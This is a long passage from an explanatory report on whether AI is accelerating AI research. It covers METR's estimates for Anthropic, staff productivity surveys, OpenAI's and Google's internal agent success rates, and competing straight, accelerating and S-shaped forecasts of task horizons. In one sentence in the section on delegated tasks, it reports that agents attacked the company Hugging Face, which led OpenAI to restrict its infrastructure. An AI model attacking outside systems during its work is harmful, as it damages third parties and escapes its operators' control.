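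People also mean different things by productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* strictly defines the earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Anthropic would have to value its current AI tools as much as it would value staff who had no AI but did four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings. The article considers a gain that large very unlikely. Someone who finishes a coding task in a quarter of the usual time may honestly report a fourfold gain without coming close to that standard.

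In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that people reported a median threefold gain in speed from AI tools, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, which suggests a rising trend. But they estimated the 2025 figure from memory, and METR saw reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains.

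Counting code avoids relying on memory. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), the first author of METR's original horizon paper, argues that under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output. A simple model based on such assumptions multiplies the contributions of coding and other work, with each raised to the power of its weight. If coding has a weight of one third, eight times as much code with no change in other work doubles output, since 8^(1/3) = 2.

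The argument assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025. If half of the new code is padding, the same calculation gives 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Code counts are a good sign that researchers work differently now, but they can't show whether AI has doubled the pace of progress.

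### From faster researchers to faster progress

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the opposite direction. She starts with the pace of progress and calculates how large a speedup researchers would need to produce it. She had no part in METR's assessment and did not see the full version. Her calculation has three steps.

Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If compute grows at its old rate, any extra progress has to come from better methods. Cotra estimates that methods would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double, and she widens the range to 2 to 3 times because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

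Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the pace of improvement grows with the square root of labour. Tripling the pace then takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much. The easiest ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so sustaining the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra settles on about ten times, with wide uncertainty, and notes that this is close to the 12 times that staff report.

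The agreement is looser than it looks. In her model, if better methods account for a fraction *f* of normal progress and AI multiplies labour by *L*, overall progress speeds up by

1 + *f* × (√*L* − 1),

before allowing for ideas that get harder to find. Her range of 2.5 to 3 corresponds to *f* between a half and two thirds. The table shows what this formula gives for several estimates of *L*.

| Speedup of labour | Where the estimate comes from | Speedup of progress |
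|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Greenblatt's estimate for Mythos Preview | 1.1 to 1.2 times |
| 4 times | Staff reports for Mythos Preview | 1.5 to 1.7 times |
| 6 times | Staff reports for Mythos 5 | 1.7 to 2.0 times |
| 12 times | Staff reports for the best internal model | 2.2 to 2.6 times |

If AI contributes 80% of METR's acceleration, it raises the pace by 72%, which requires a labour speedup of only four to six times. Either staff overstate their gains by a factor of two or three, or good ideas have become much harder to find, or AI contributes more than METR estimates. The result also depends on how much compute limits research. For methods to improve 2.5 times as fast, labour must speed up 4.6 times if its exponent is 0.6 instead of 0.5, and almost ten times if the exponent is 0.4.

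This makes the surveys poor support for METR's figure of 1.9, but they still help in judging whether AI could be the main cause of a doubling. That would be hard to believe if researchers reported gains of only 20% or 30%, but the gains they report are well above that, even after a large downward adjustment.

### A speedup that may have reached OpenAI first

The most direct challenge to an explanation based on AI assistance comes from comparing companies. In November 2026, nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI and Anthropic had each roughly doubled their pace of progress once, but at different times. OpenAI sped up in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Its models then set most of the records on the public index, so what looked like a change in the whole field was largely a change at OpenAI. Anthropic did not speed up until late 2025.

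The frontier is not moving four times as fast as before 2024, as it would be if AI assistance had added a second doubling to the first. nostalgebraist therefore suspects that Anthropic's speedup came from the same source as OpenAI's, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, but arrived later. Nobody attributed the 2024 change to coding agents, which were too weak at the time.

OpenAI's scores on the public index fit this account. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, its best score rose by about 16 points a year, close to the earlier rate of 14.8. The Pro version costs more to run, which slightly inflates the later rate. OpenAI also had capable coding agents by then. If such agents had doubled progress wherever companies used them heavily, a larger increase should have begun to appear.

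It is less clear from the public scores when Anthropic sped up. Its best score rose from 130 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 155 with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, or about 15 points a year. It then rose to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 22 points a year. These three scores fit a speed-up that began with the Mythos models as well as one that began in late 2025. The first could be due to larger models, and the second to a late start with reinforcement learning.

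The timing is another difficulty for nostalgebraist's explanation, because Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a reasoning mode in February 2025, at least seven months before the break. The explanation could still be right, since a company can offer a reasoning mode long before it trains models this way on a large scale. It is also compatible with METR's finding about compute, because Anthropic could have moved compute into reinforcement learning while its total compute grew at the usual rate.

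METR had data on reinforcement learning and on compute in individual areas of training, and it still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. This is the best reason to prefer its explanation, although the public can't see the data. The two accounts overlap, since METR believes other causes mattered more in late 2025. They differ most about October 2026. If reinforcement learning caused the whole change, removing AI assistants would hardly slow Anthropic down, whereas METR's estimates imply that Anthropic would lose more than a third of its current pace.

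Future scores can help tell the two explanations apart. A late start with reinforcement learning should produce one new slope that holds for some time or fades. Growing help from AI should keep making Anthropic's line steeper, and eventually OpenAI's too. dprkay thinks Anthropic's line has already steepened again, from about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 to about 2 times now. There are so few recent models that this conclusion depends heavily on the unreleased ones.

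### Anthropic's estimates and its threshold

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gave a lower figure than METR's. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says the report covered the period up to 15 July and disclosed Model 2, which Anthropic did not plan to release.

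This need not contradict METR's result, because the comparisons differ. METR's figure of 1.9 is the pace of progress now relative to the pace before October 2025. Anthropic compared its current work with the same work without AI. If AI accounts for 80% of METR's acceleration, progress is now about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI (1.9/1.18). So even in October, METR's central estimates were compatible with what Anthropic had said in August.

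KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR nevertheless thought the public August report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, and finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

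Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra describes two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, overall capabilities improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs. In its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the US public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra believes Anthropic has already met it.

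METR's AECI estimate is too uncertain to show whether the ratio is above 2. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 implies a 37% chance that the ratio is at least 2 when the distribution is centred on 1.9, and a 56% chance when it is centred on the interval's midpoint. Neither calculation accounts for the problems with dates and unreleased models.

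The policy's baseline makes the test harder to pass because it is the fastest sustained rate before AI's help mattered, while METR used a trend fitted to the whole earlier period. If Anthropic had once sustained a rate 10% above that trend, its scores would now have to rise 2.2 times as fast as METR's baseline, and the chances would fall to between 18% and 33%. But the word "expect" makes the test easier to pass, because Anthropic can meet the condition before its measured pace has doubled. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and has little confidence in that finding.

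McCandlish said on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood relative to the policy.

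## Research work inside OpenAI and Google: do benchmark trends carry over?

METR's estimate for Anthropic may hold only for tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Since September 2026, OpenAI and Google have published figures on how often agents succeed at jobs that the companies' own researchers give them. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues from these figures that agents can reliably do only short pieces of real research work, and that the length of those pieces is growing much more slowly than benchmarks suggest.

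### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI published the first figures, for January to July, on 6 September in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to a comment in the discussion thread *research acceleration the view inside openai*, OpenAI drew a random 2% of conversations from those seven months. An AI "agentic classifier" judged whether the agent had succeeded at each task. OpenAI then grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person, using estimates rather than measured times. It left out tasks with an unclear outcome and any monthly figure based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

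OpenAI reported that success rates had generally risen in several of the length groups. It also said it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

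On 18 November, OpenAI extended the series to October in a second report with the same main title, *Research acceleration*. Between March and October, agents' estimated success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI figures with two reported in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

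| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25% |

### Naam's two readings

In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam estimated an 80% horizon from the charts because OpenAI's September text gave none. Naam reported that agents had completed 86% of tasks under 15 minutes without help, and put their 80% horizon at roughly 15 minutes for January to July. Results for July alone looked similar to those for the whole period.

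He compared this with Epoch AI's rough conversion from index scores to horizons, which implied 80% horizons of about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development, had also implied about 11 hours by July 2026. Naam read Anthropic's figures the same way. Anthropic's models collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none entirely on their own. AI was doing more of the work, but Naam saw no sign yet that progress had sped up, according to the summary in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

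After OpenAI's second report, Naam estimated in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the company's 80% horizon was 16 minutes, a figure he had raised to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. The horizon implied by index scores was 33 times as long. He found that the 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied.

Google DeepMind published a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model. Naam reads it as showing an 80% horizon of about nine minutes, and the index-based estimate is 41 times as long. The chart covers only one period, so it can't show how fast the horizon is growing.

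The companies measured success rates, and Naam estimated the horizons and ratios. His ratio of 33 also compares a horizon for real work with one converted from index scores rather than measured. METR measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is only 12 times as long as 16 minutes. But OpenAI's researchers had newer models by October, so 12 is probably too low.

### Two horizons from the same figures

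Naam's argument depends on using 80% success. OpenAI's November figures can also give a rough 50% horizon, which behaves very differently. This estimate comes from drawing METR's logistic curve through the two success rates for each month, assuming that typical tasks in the two length groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the groups' geometric midpoints.

In March, the odds of success were 0.30 to 1 in the shorter group and 0.15 to 1 in the longer one, so doubling a task's length halved the odds. At that rate, the odds must double 1.74 times to rise from 0.30 to even, and each doubling requires halving the task's length. This puts the 50% horizon at 2.8 / 2^1.74 hours, or 51 minutes. By October, doubling the length reduced the odds by only 37%.

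| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

On OpenAI's real work, the horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, while the horizon at 80% success hardly changed. The 50% doubling time is not much longer than the 131 days (4.3 months) on METR's revised suite.

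Each month's curve is fitted to only two success rates, and the 80% horizon is an extrapolation to tasks much shorter than two hours. But the result fits Naam's September reading. At seven and a half minutes, both curves give a success rate of 87%, close to the 86% he reported for tasks under 15 minutes. Agents seem to have become much better at long tasks but no better at short ones.

A likely reason is that some requests fail however short they are, because the goal is unclear, a tool is broken or the classifier misjudges the outcome. If 14% of requests fail in this way, an agent has to succeed at 93% of the others to reach 80% overall. With the slope METR found on its original suite, the 80% horizon would then be a quarter as long as it would be without those failures. Lowering the share from 14% to 10% would make the horizon 1.8 times as long. Naam adjusted for some of these failures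 and says his overall conclusions hardly change, but an 80% horizon is very sensitive to the size of the adjustment.

Naam thinks the low reliability on short tasks matters because fully autonomous research would require an agent to complete many of them in a row. A 5.7-hour task is about 21 stretches of 16 minutes, so if failures compounded, an agent with an 80% chance of getting through each stretch would have a 1% chance of finishing. OpenAI's agents finished 35% of such tasks in October, so they must either recover from many of their mistakes or fail at short tasks for reasons that don't recur at every step. The 80% horizon is therefore a poor guide to performance on longer tasks, although a 35% success rate is still far too low for unsupervised research.

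The slow growth from June to October is also weaker evidence than it seems. iXBT reports that OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At five points per doubling, that rate implies only about one doubling in four months. On the October curve, one doubling of the 80% horizon would raise the success rate on 16-minute tasks from 72% to 80%. A modest change in what researchers ask agents to do could hide an improvement of that size.

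### Why real work gives shorter horizons

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* quotes the designers of HCAST, METR's largest source of tasks, who wrote their instructions to be unambiguous and to require little outside context. They acknowledged that software engineers usually need earlier context that is hard to describe briefly, and that much real work has no simple scoring rule. For example, an OpenAI researcher who asks an agent to fix a slow training run may not know what a good fix would look like, and the relevant code may be spread over a large codebase.

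The length of a task also depends on how well the person doing it knows the existing code. When METR tried real problems from its own code, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the maintainers. OpenAI doesn't say in its description of the method whose working time its estimates represent. If they represent researchers who know the code, the same job would count as much longer on METR's scale. In that case, dividing Naam's ratio of 33 by five to 18 would make the horizon on real work only about two to seven times shorter than the benchmark's.

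Different definitions of success account for some of the rest. Agents get no help in a benchmark run, but a researcher watching an agent may step in to save ten minutes. The task then no longer counts as an unassisted success, even if the agent would have finished it alone. In March, 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks succeeded without help. If people helped with more than half of all the successful tasks of that length, then more than 26% were completed with or without help.

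Anthropic's automation index uses another standard. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). The same task could therefore count towards Anthropic's 26% and be a failure in OpenAI's series.

Some errors have the opposite effect. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. If the classifier misses such mistakes, the real success rates are lower than OpenAI's figures. Excluding tasks with unclear outcomes may also remove much of the messiest work.

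### Researchers choose which tasks to delegate

METR gives every model the same tasks, but OpenAI's researchers decide each month which tasks to give their agents. As agents improve, people trust them with harder jobs, which can hold down the measured success rate. In the invented example below, researchers delegate 100 tasks each month, each of which would take a person about three hours.

| | Routine tasks completed | Hard tasks completed | Overall success |
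|---|---|---|---|
| March | 48 of 80 (60%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 50% |
| October | 30 of 40 (75%) | 18 of 60 (30%) | 48% |

The agents improved at both kinds of task, but their overall success rate fell because hard tasks rose from a fifth of the total to three fifths. With the March mix of tasks, the October agents would have succeeded 66% of the time. Sorting tasks by length doesn't remove the problem, since two tasks that each take a person three hours can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent.

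OpenAI saw researchers delegate higher-level and longer tasks over the year, so agents could be improving even if their success rate stayed flat. But researchers also learn what agents are good at. Between January and August, agents' work on monitoring runs and giving technical help grew notably, and these two kinds of work have the highest success rates. If agents worked only on monitoring and on code for serving models, and monitoring rose from 20% to 50% of the total, overall success would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents.

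Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI therefore warned that its rising success rates may partly reflect changes in what researchers delegate. The warning applies equally to the five-month doubling time above and to Naam's flat 80% horizon. The success rates alone don't show the size or direction of the bias.

The months that Naam compared were also unusual. In July, after agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI shut down part of its training infrastructure and restored it with tighter restrictions, and in August it moved work on Astra into more secure environments. Agents may therefore have met more access restrictions in October than in June. They were probably also doing a different mix of jobs, because safety and alignment work grew quickly over the year.

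### METR's developer trials

METR ran into a similar selection problem when measuring how much AI speeds up programmers. In a randomised trial from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with the AI tools available then (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

In August 2025, METR began a larger trial, and by February 2026 it had data on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

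METR considers these numbers unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit of AI. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

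A few such omissions can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 10 hours by hand and 9.6 hours with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. Across all ten, AI saves 33% of the time. If the developer doesn't submit the last two, METR measures a saving of 4%.

OpenAI's records contain only tasks that people chose to give to an agent, while METR's trial contained only tasks that people were willing to do without one. These choices change as the tools improve, so comparing two dates can give the wrong growth rate even if researchers judge every task correctly. METR's random assignment keeps the comparison fair within its sample, but it doesn't account for the tasks that people left out. METR now plans other designs, including short, intensive trials and fixed tasks that developers can't choose.

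### How forecasters have responded

Naam grants that METR and *AI 2027* had expected horizons to be shorter on real work. *AI 2027* gave its task lengths on METR's scale, so much shorter horizons on real work don't by themselves refute the scenario, though slower growth in those horizons would be a more serious problem.

In November, forecasters responded mainly to other evidence, METR's assessment of Anthropic. *AI 2027* and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published new predictions after it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi says he thinks forecasters are right to move towards earlier dates, though he worries that some people are overreacting. METR's assessment doesn't settle whether Anthropic's gains extend to the messier work in OpenAI's records.

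The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a reason to expect benchmark trends to carry over to AI research. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, he compares AI research to mathematics, where models could not add reliably in 2023 but have since reportedly solved a famous open problem in 88 hours. He thinks both fields reward persistently trying many accessible ideas. The comparison works best for research ideas that an agent can test with few resources and score automatically. It works less well for choosing what to investigate, where OpenAI's researchers still complain about their agents' judgement.

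80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* treats the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting advanced AI. Other attempts to measure this gap include simulated vending-machine businesses and a real café and shop whose AI managers must deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

### What a flat series would show

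A company could make its series much more informative by giving each new model the same sample of old requests. If success on those requests stayed flat while benchmark horizons kept doubling, that would be strong evidence that the benchmark gains weren't carrying over to this kind of work. The benchmark trend could still be accurate for benchmark tasks, but forecasters could no longer use it to predict when agents will take over research. A flat success rate on whatever researchers delegate is much weaker evidence, because researchers may be delegating harder work as the agents improve.

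Forecasts also depend on whether the gap is constant or growing. If real-work horizons stay at 1/33 of benchmark horizons, every milestone arrives five doublings later, or about 22 months at the 131-day rate. If instead the benchmark horizon doubles every 131 days and the real-work horizon every 19 months, the gap grows more than fourfold each year, and so does the error of a forecast that leaves it out.

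The 19-month figure applies to work that agents must finish reliably without help, as full automation of research would require. For supervised work, the faster growth of the 50% horizon is more relevant, because a researcher can check the result and try again. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career human engineer with a 2024 model. That small poll is compatible with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, since an assistant can be very useful without being reliable enough to work unsupervised.

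## Straight, accelerating and S-shaped forecasts of the same data

Forecasts several years ahead depend more on which curve is used to extend the measurements than on the measurements themselves. Forecasters have used a straight line on a logarithmic scale, an accelerating curve on which each doubling takes less time than the last, and an S-curve that approaches a ceiling. The table shows all three from the same starting point, in multiples of today's time horizon. On the straight line, the horizon doubles every four months. On the accelerating curve, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The S-curve starts at almost the same rate but has a ceiling of 32 times today's horizon.

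| | Now | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 1 | 2.9 | 10 | 51 | 415 |
| Straight | 1 | 2.8 | 8 | 23 | 64 |
| S-shaped | 1 | 2.7 | 6.6 | 13 | 22 |

After a year, the highest forecast is only 1.6 times the lowest. A single horizon estimate can easily be off by a factor of two, so one new model's estimate couldn't show which curve was right. The highest forecast is almost four times the lowest after 18 months, and 19 times the lowest after two years.

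By then the test may no longer have tasks that are hard enough. Starting from a 12-hour horizon, even the S-curve reaches 79 hours within a year, well beyond the longest task in METR's old suite.

### The straight line's record

The case for a straight line is that it has only two parameters and closely fitted 11 doublings over six years. In METR's January 2026 note, one of the original paper's main authors still stood by its two main results, a doubling time of six to seven months and a one-month horizon around 2030.

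Both now look too slow. According to the note, horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, whereas a seven-month doubling time would give 2.4-fold growth. If GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take people a working week, as press reports say, a one-month horizon is two doublings away. Even at seven months per doubling, that horizon would arrive in November 2027, before the revised paper's 80% interval begins in mid-2028.

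Straight lines with shorter doubling times have done better since 2024. But forecasters who keep steepening the line give up the simplicity of a single straight line and are drawing an accelerating curve in short straight pieces.

### Doublings that get shorter

The best-known accelerating forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the research group that published *AI 2027*. Suppose the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes *q* times as long as the one before. Then *n* doublings take

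*d*(1 − *qⁿ*) / (1 − *q*) months.

With *d* = 4 and *q* = 0.9, ten doublings take 26 months instead of the 40 on a straight line. As *n* grows, *qⁿ* shrinks towards zero, so the total time for *n* doublings approaches *d*/(1 − *q*), which is also 40 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so the horizon becomes infinite at month 40.

Curves like this can fit the past about as well as a straight line. Each row of the next table describes a curve through the same two points, GPT-2's horizon of about two seconds in February 2019 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of an hour in February 2025. The rows differ only in how much less time each doubling takes than the one before.

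| Reduction per doubling | GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Horizon becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 minutes | 3.3 hours | 6.7 hours | never |
| 5% | 3.3 minutes | 5.3 hours | 17 hours | April 2033 |
| 7.5% | 2.5 minutes | 8 hours | 38 hours | September 2029 |
| 10% | 1.9 minutes | 15 hours | 166 hours | December 2027 |
| Measured or reported | 3.5 minutes | 12 hours | about 40 hours | |

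All four curves come within a factor of two of GPT-4's measured horizon, so a forecaster in early 2025 had little basis for choosing among them. By September 2026, their predictions differed by up to a factor of 25. The reported figure for Astra is close to the prediction based on a 7.5% reduction in doubling time, and far from those based on a constant doubling time or a 10% reduction.

That doesn't establish an accelerating curve, because a straight line that starts at Claude 3.7 Sonnet and doubles every 3.6 months gives Astra 34 hours. By September 2027, this line and the 7.5% curve will differ by more than a factor of three. The comparison also relies on a second-hand figure for Astra and an uncertain one for GPT-2.

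Long forecasts depend heavily on how much shorter each doubling is than the last. The AI Futures Project's main milestone is the "automated coder", a system so good that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to METR's note, changing only the parameter that controls how fast doublings shorten can move this milestone from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data on the parameter's value.

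The starting horizon, in contrast, has little effect on the date. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, a model with a one-hour horizon reaches one month of work after 22 months. A model with a one-second horizon, 3,600 times shorter, gets there after 35 months. On a straight-line forecast, the shorter starting horizon would add almost four years instead of 13 months. The date in the accelerating forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed reduction, and agreement with today's horizons does little to support that forecast.

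### Whether skills carry over to longer tasks

One argument that doubling times will shrink is that long tasks all need the same general skills, such as planning and correcting errors. As Todd summarises it, an AI that can complete tasks lasting several weeks should also be able to complete tasks lasting several months. Going from one month to two would then require less new ability than going from one minute to two did.

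A reader who replied to Todd had come to reject this view, arguing that a junior programmer who can build a major feature over several weeks is not necessarily as good as a senior one at directing a million-line project over several years. Longer projects can require different skills as well as more of the same ones. The objection is strongest for design and management, and weaker for long tasks made up of many short pieces with clear tests, which are closer to what METR measures.

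Another version of the argument is that an AI that could do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon, because there would be no task length at which it began to fail. Horizons that double at a constant rate never become infinite, so if such an AI is possible, the curve must bend upwards at some point. METR's note calls this a good argument, but it doesn't indicate when the curve will bend or how sharply.

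An infinite horizon may also be a smaller achievement than it sounds. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) compares the horizon to the mean time between failures, an engineering measure that becomes infinite when a machine stops failing. On the half-life curve Ord proposed in 2025, a model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds at 93% of one-hour tasks, one with a 100-hour horizon at 99.3%, and one with an infinite horizon at 100%. A model with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

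This weakens the link between a steep horizon curve and an intelligence explosion. But it makes a superexponential horizon trend more plausible, because steady improvement in reliability is enough to produce one.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The other argument for acceleration is feedback. Better AI does more of the research that produces the next AI, so each improvement comes sooner. Many models of this process use an equation that Ord traces to the economist Charles Jones. If *A* is the efficiency of AI software and *L* is the amount of research labour, then

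d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ*A*^(1 − β),

where δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is above zero if new ideas get harder to find.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling the software's efficiency then doubles the research labour, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. Ideas also become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the previous one. In the earlier example, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, λ exceeds β by about 0.15.

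If λ is 0.5, β is 0.35 and the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings take 26 months. If β is 0.65 instead, each doubling takes 11% longer than the last, and ten take 67 months. In the second case, progress would slow much faster without feedback, but the feedback isn't strong enough to prevent the slowdown.

In this equation, *A* measures how efficiently AI labour runs, so it can't be read directly as a time horizon or an index score. Ord calls the result a labour explosion and notes that the equation leaves out research that makes the AI more intelligent. Human labour and growing computing power also contribute today. Evidence that AI has sped up research at Anthropic shows that the loop exists, but not whether β is above or below λ.

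### Growth that speeds up and then settles

The infinite horizon at month 40 also depends on treating progress as continuous. Developers have to design, train and test one system before it can help build the next. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite improvement. Capability can then grow faster than any exponential, but it can't become infinite by a fixed date.

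Under the theorem, growth becomes infinite by a fixed date only if generation times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum and total improvement has no ceiling. If the generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum grows without limit and there is no such date, however large each improvement is. If they are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, their sum is 2, and even a fixed improvement per generation is enough.

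Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. Some loops are short, such as an agent rewriting the software around itself, but they improve only a small part of the system. Designing a better pre-training method takes months, and replacing today's chip-making machines could take decades.

A minimum generation time changes the example above very little at first. Suppose each generation doubles capability, the first takes four months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of two months. Ten doublings take 27 months, compared with 26 without the minimum. Twenty take 47 months instead of 35, and by then growth is exponential again, with a doubling time of two months.

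Ord thinks progress under automated research could plausibly begin at the pace of human researchers, speed up as AI shortens the research loop, settle at a faster exponential rate, and level off much later. The same process would look straight, then accelerating, then straight again, and finally S-shaped, depending on when someone fitted a curve to it.

Rising growth rates are weak evidence that capability will become infinite by some date. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and the pattern continued, it would accelerate forever without ever becoming infinite. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out infinite growth unless the analyst already knows the form of the curve.

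### The S-curve and its dates

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes the most explicit case that horizons will level off. It fits a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, without taking logarithms. The curve's inflection point, where growth in hours per month is fastest, was 6 June 2025. METR had thought any inflection point was far in the future.

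They also proposed a reason for the shape. A model's horizon *h* is the product of its base capability and the improvement from reasoning:

*h* = γ₁ × *b*(*t*) × (1 + γ₂ × *r*(*t*)).

Base capability (*b*) and reasoning (*r*) both follow S-curves over time, and *r* counts only for models that use reasoning. On this account, larger models and more data first drove an exponential rise, and reasoning took over when those gains faded. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for *b* and 6 June 2026 for *r*. The forecast stayed close to METR's line until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened.

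Ge and colleagues compared the curves by their mean squared error in predicting the horizons. The right-hand column gives the square root of that error, which is the size of a typical miss in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both S-shaped | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
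| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single S-curve seems to perform much better than the other models, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because only this curve was fitted to minimise this error. METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, and the three base-and-reasoning models maximise the likelihood of the results on individual tasks.

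The errors in the table depend heavily on the fitting method. If γ₂ is close to zero, the model with two exponentials becomes a plain exponential like METR's, so it could have matched METR's error almost exactly. Its error is instead more than eight times as large. Differences of that size therefore can't be evidence about the shape of progress.

Measuring errors in minutes also gives almost all the weight to the newest models. Predicting 20 seconds for GPT-2 instead of 2, a tenfold error, adds only 0.09 to the sum of squared errors, while missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by 10% adds 188. A curve can therefore score well while fitting the first four years of the series badly. The single S-curve has one more parameter than METR's line, and the S-shaped version of the two-part model has six in all. Ge and colleagues tested every curve on the same 15 models they had used to fit it.

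### The S-curve against the 2026 measurements

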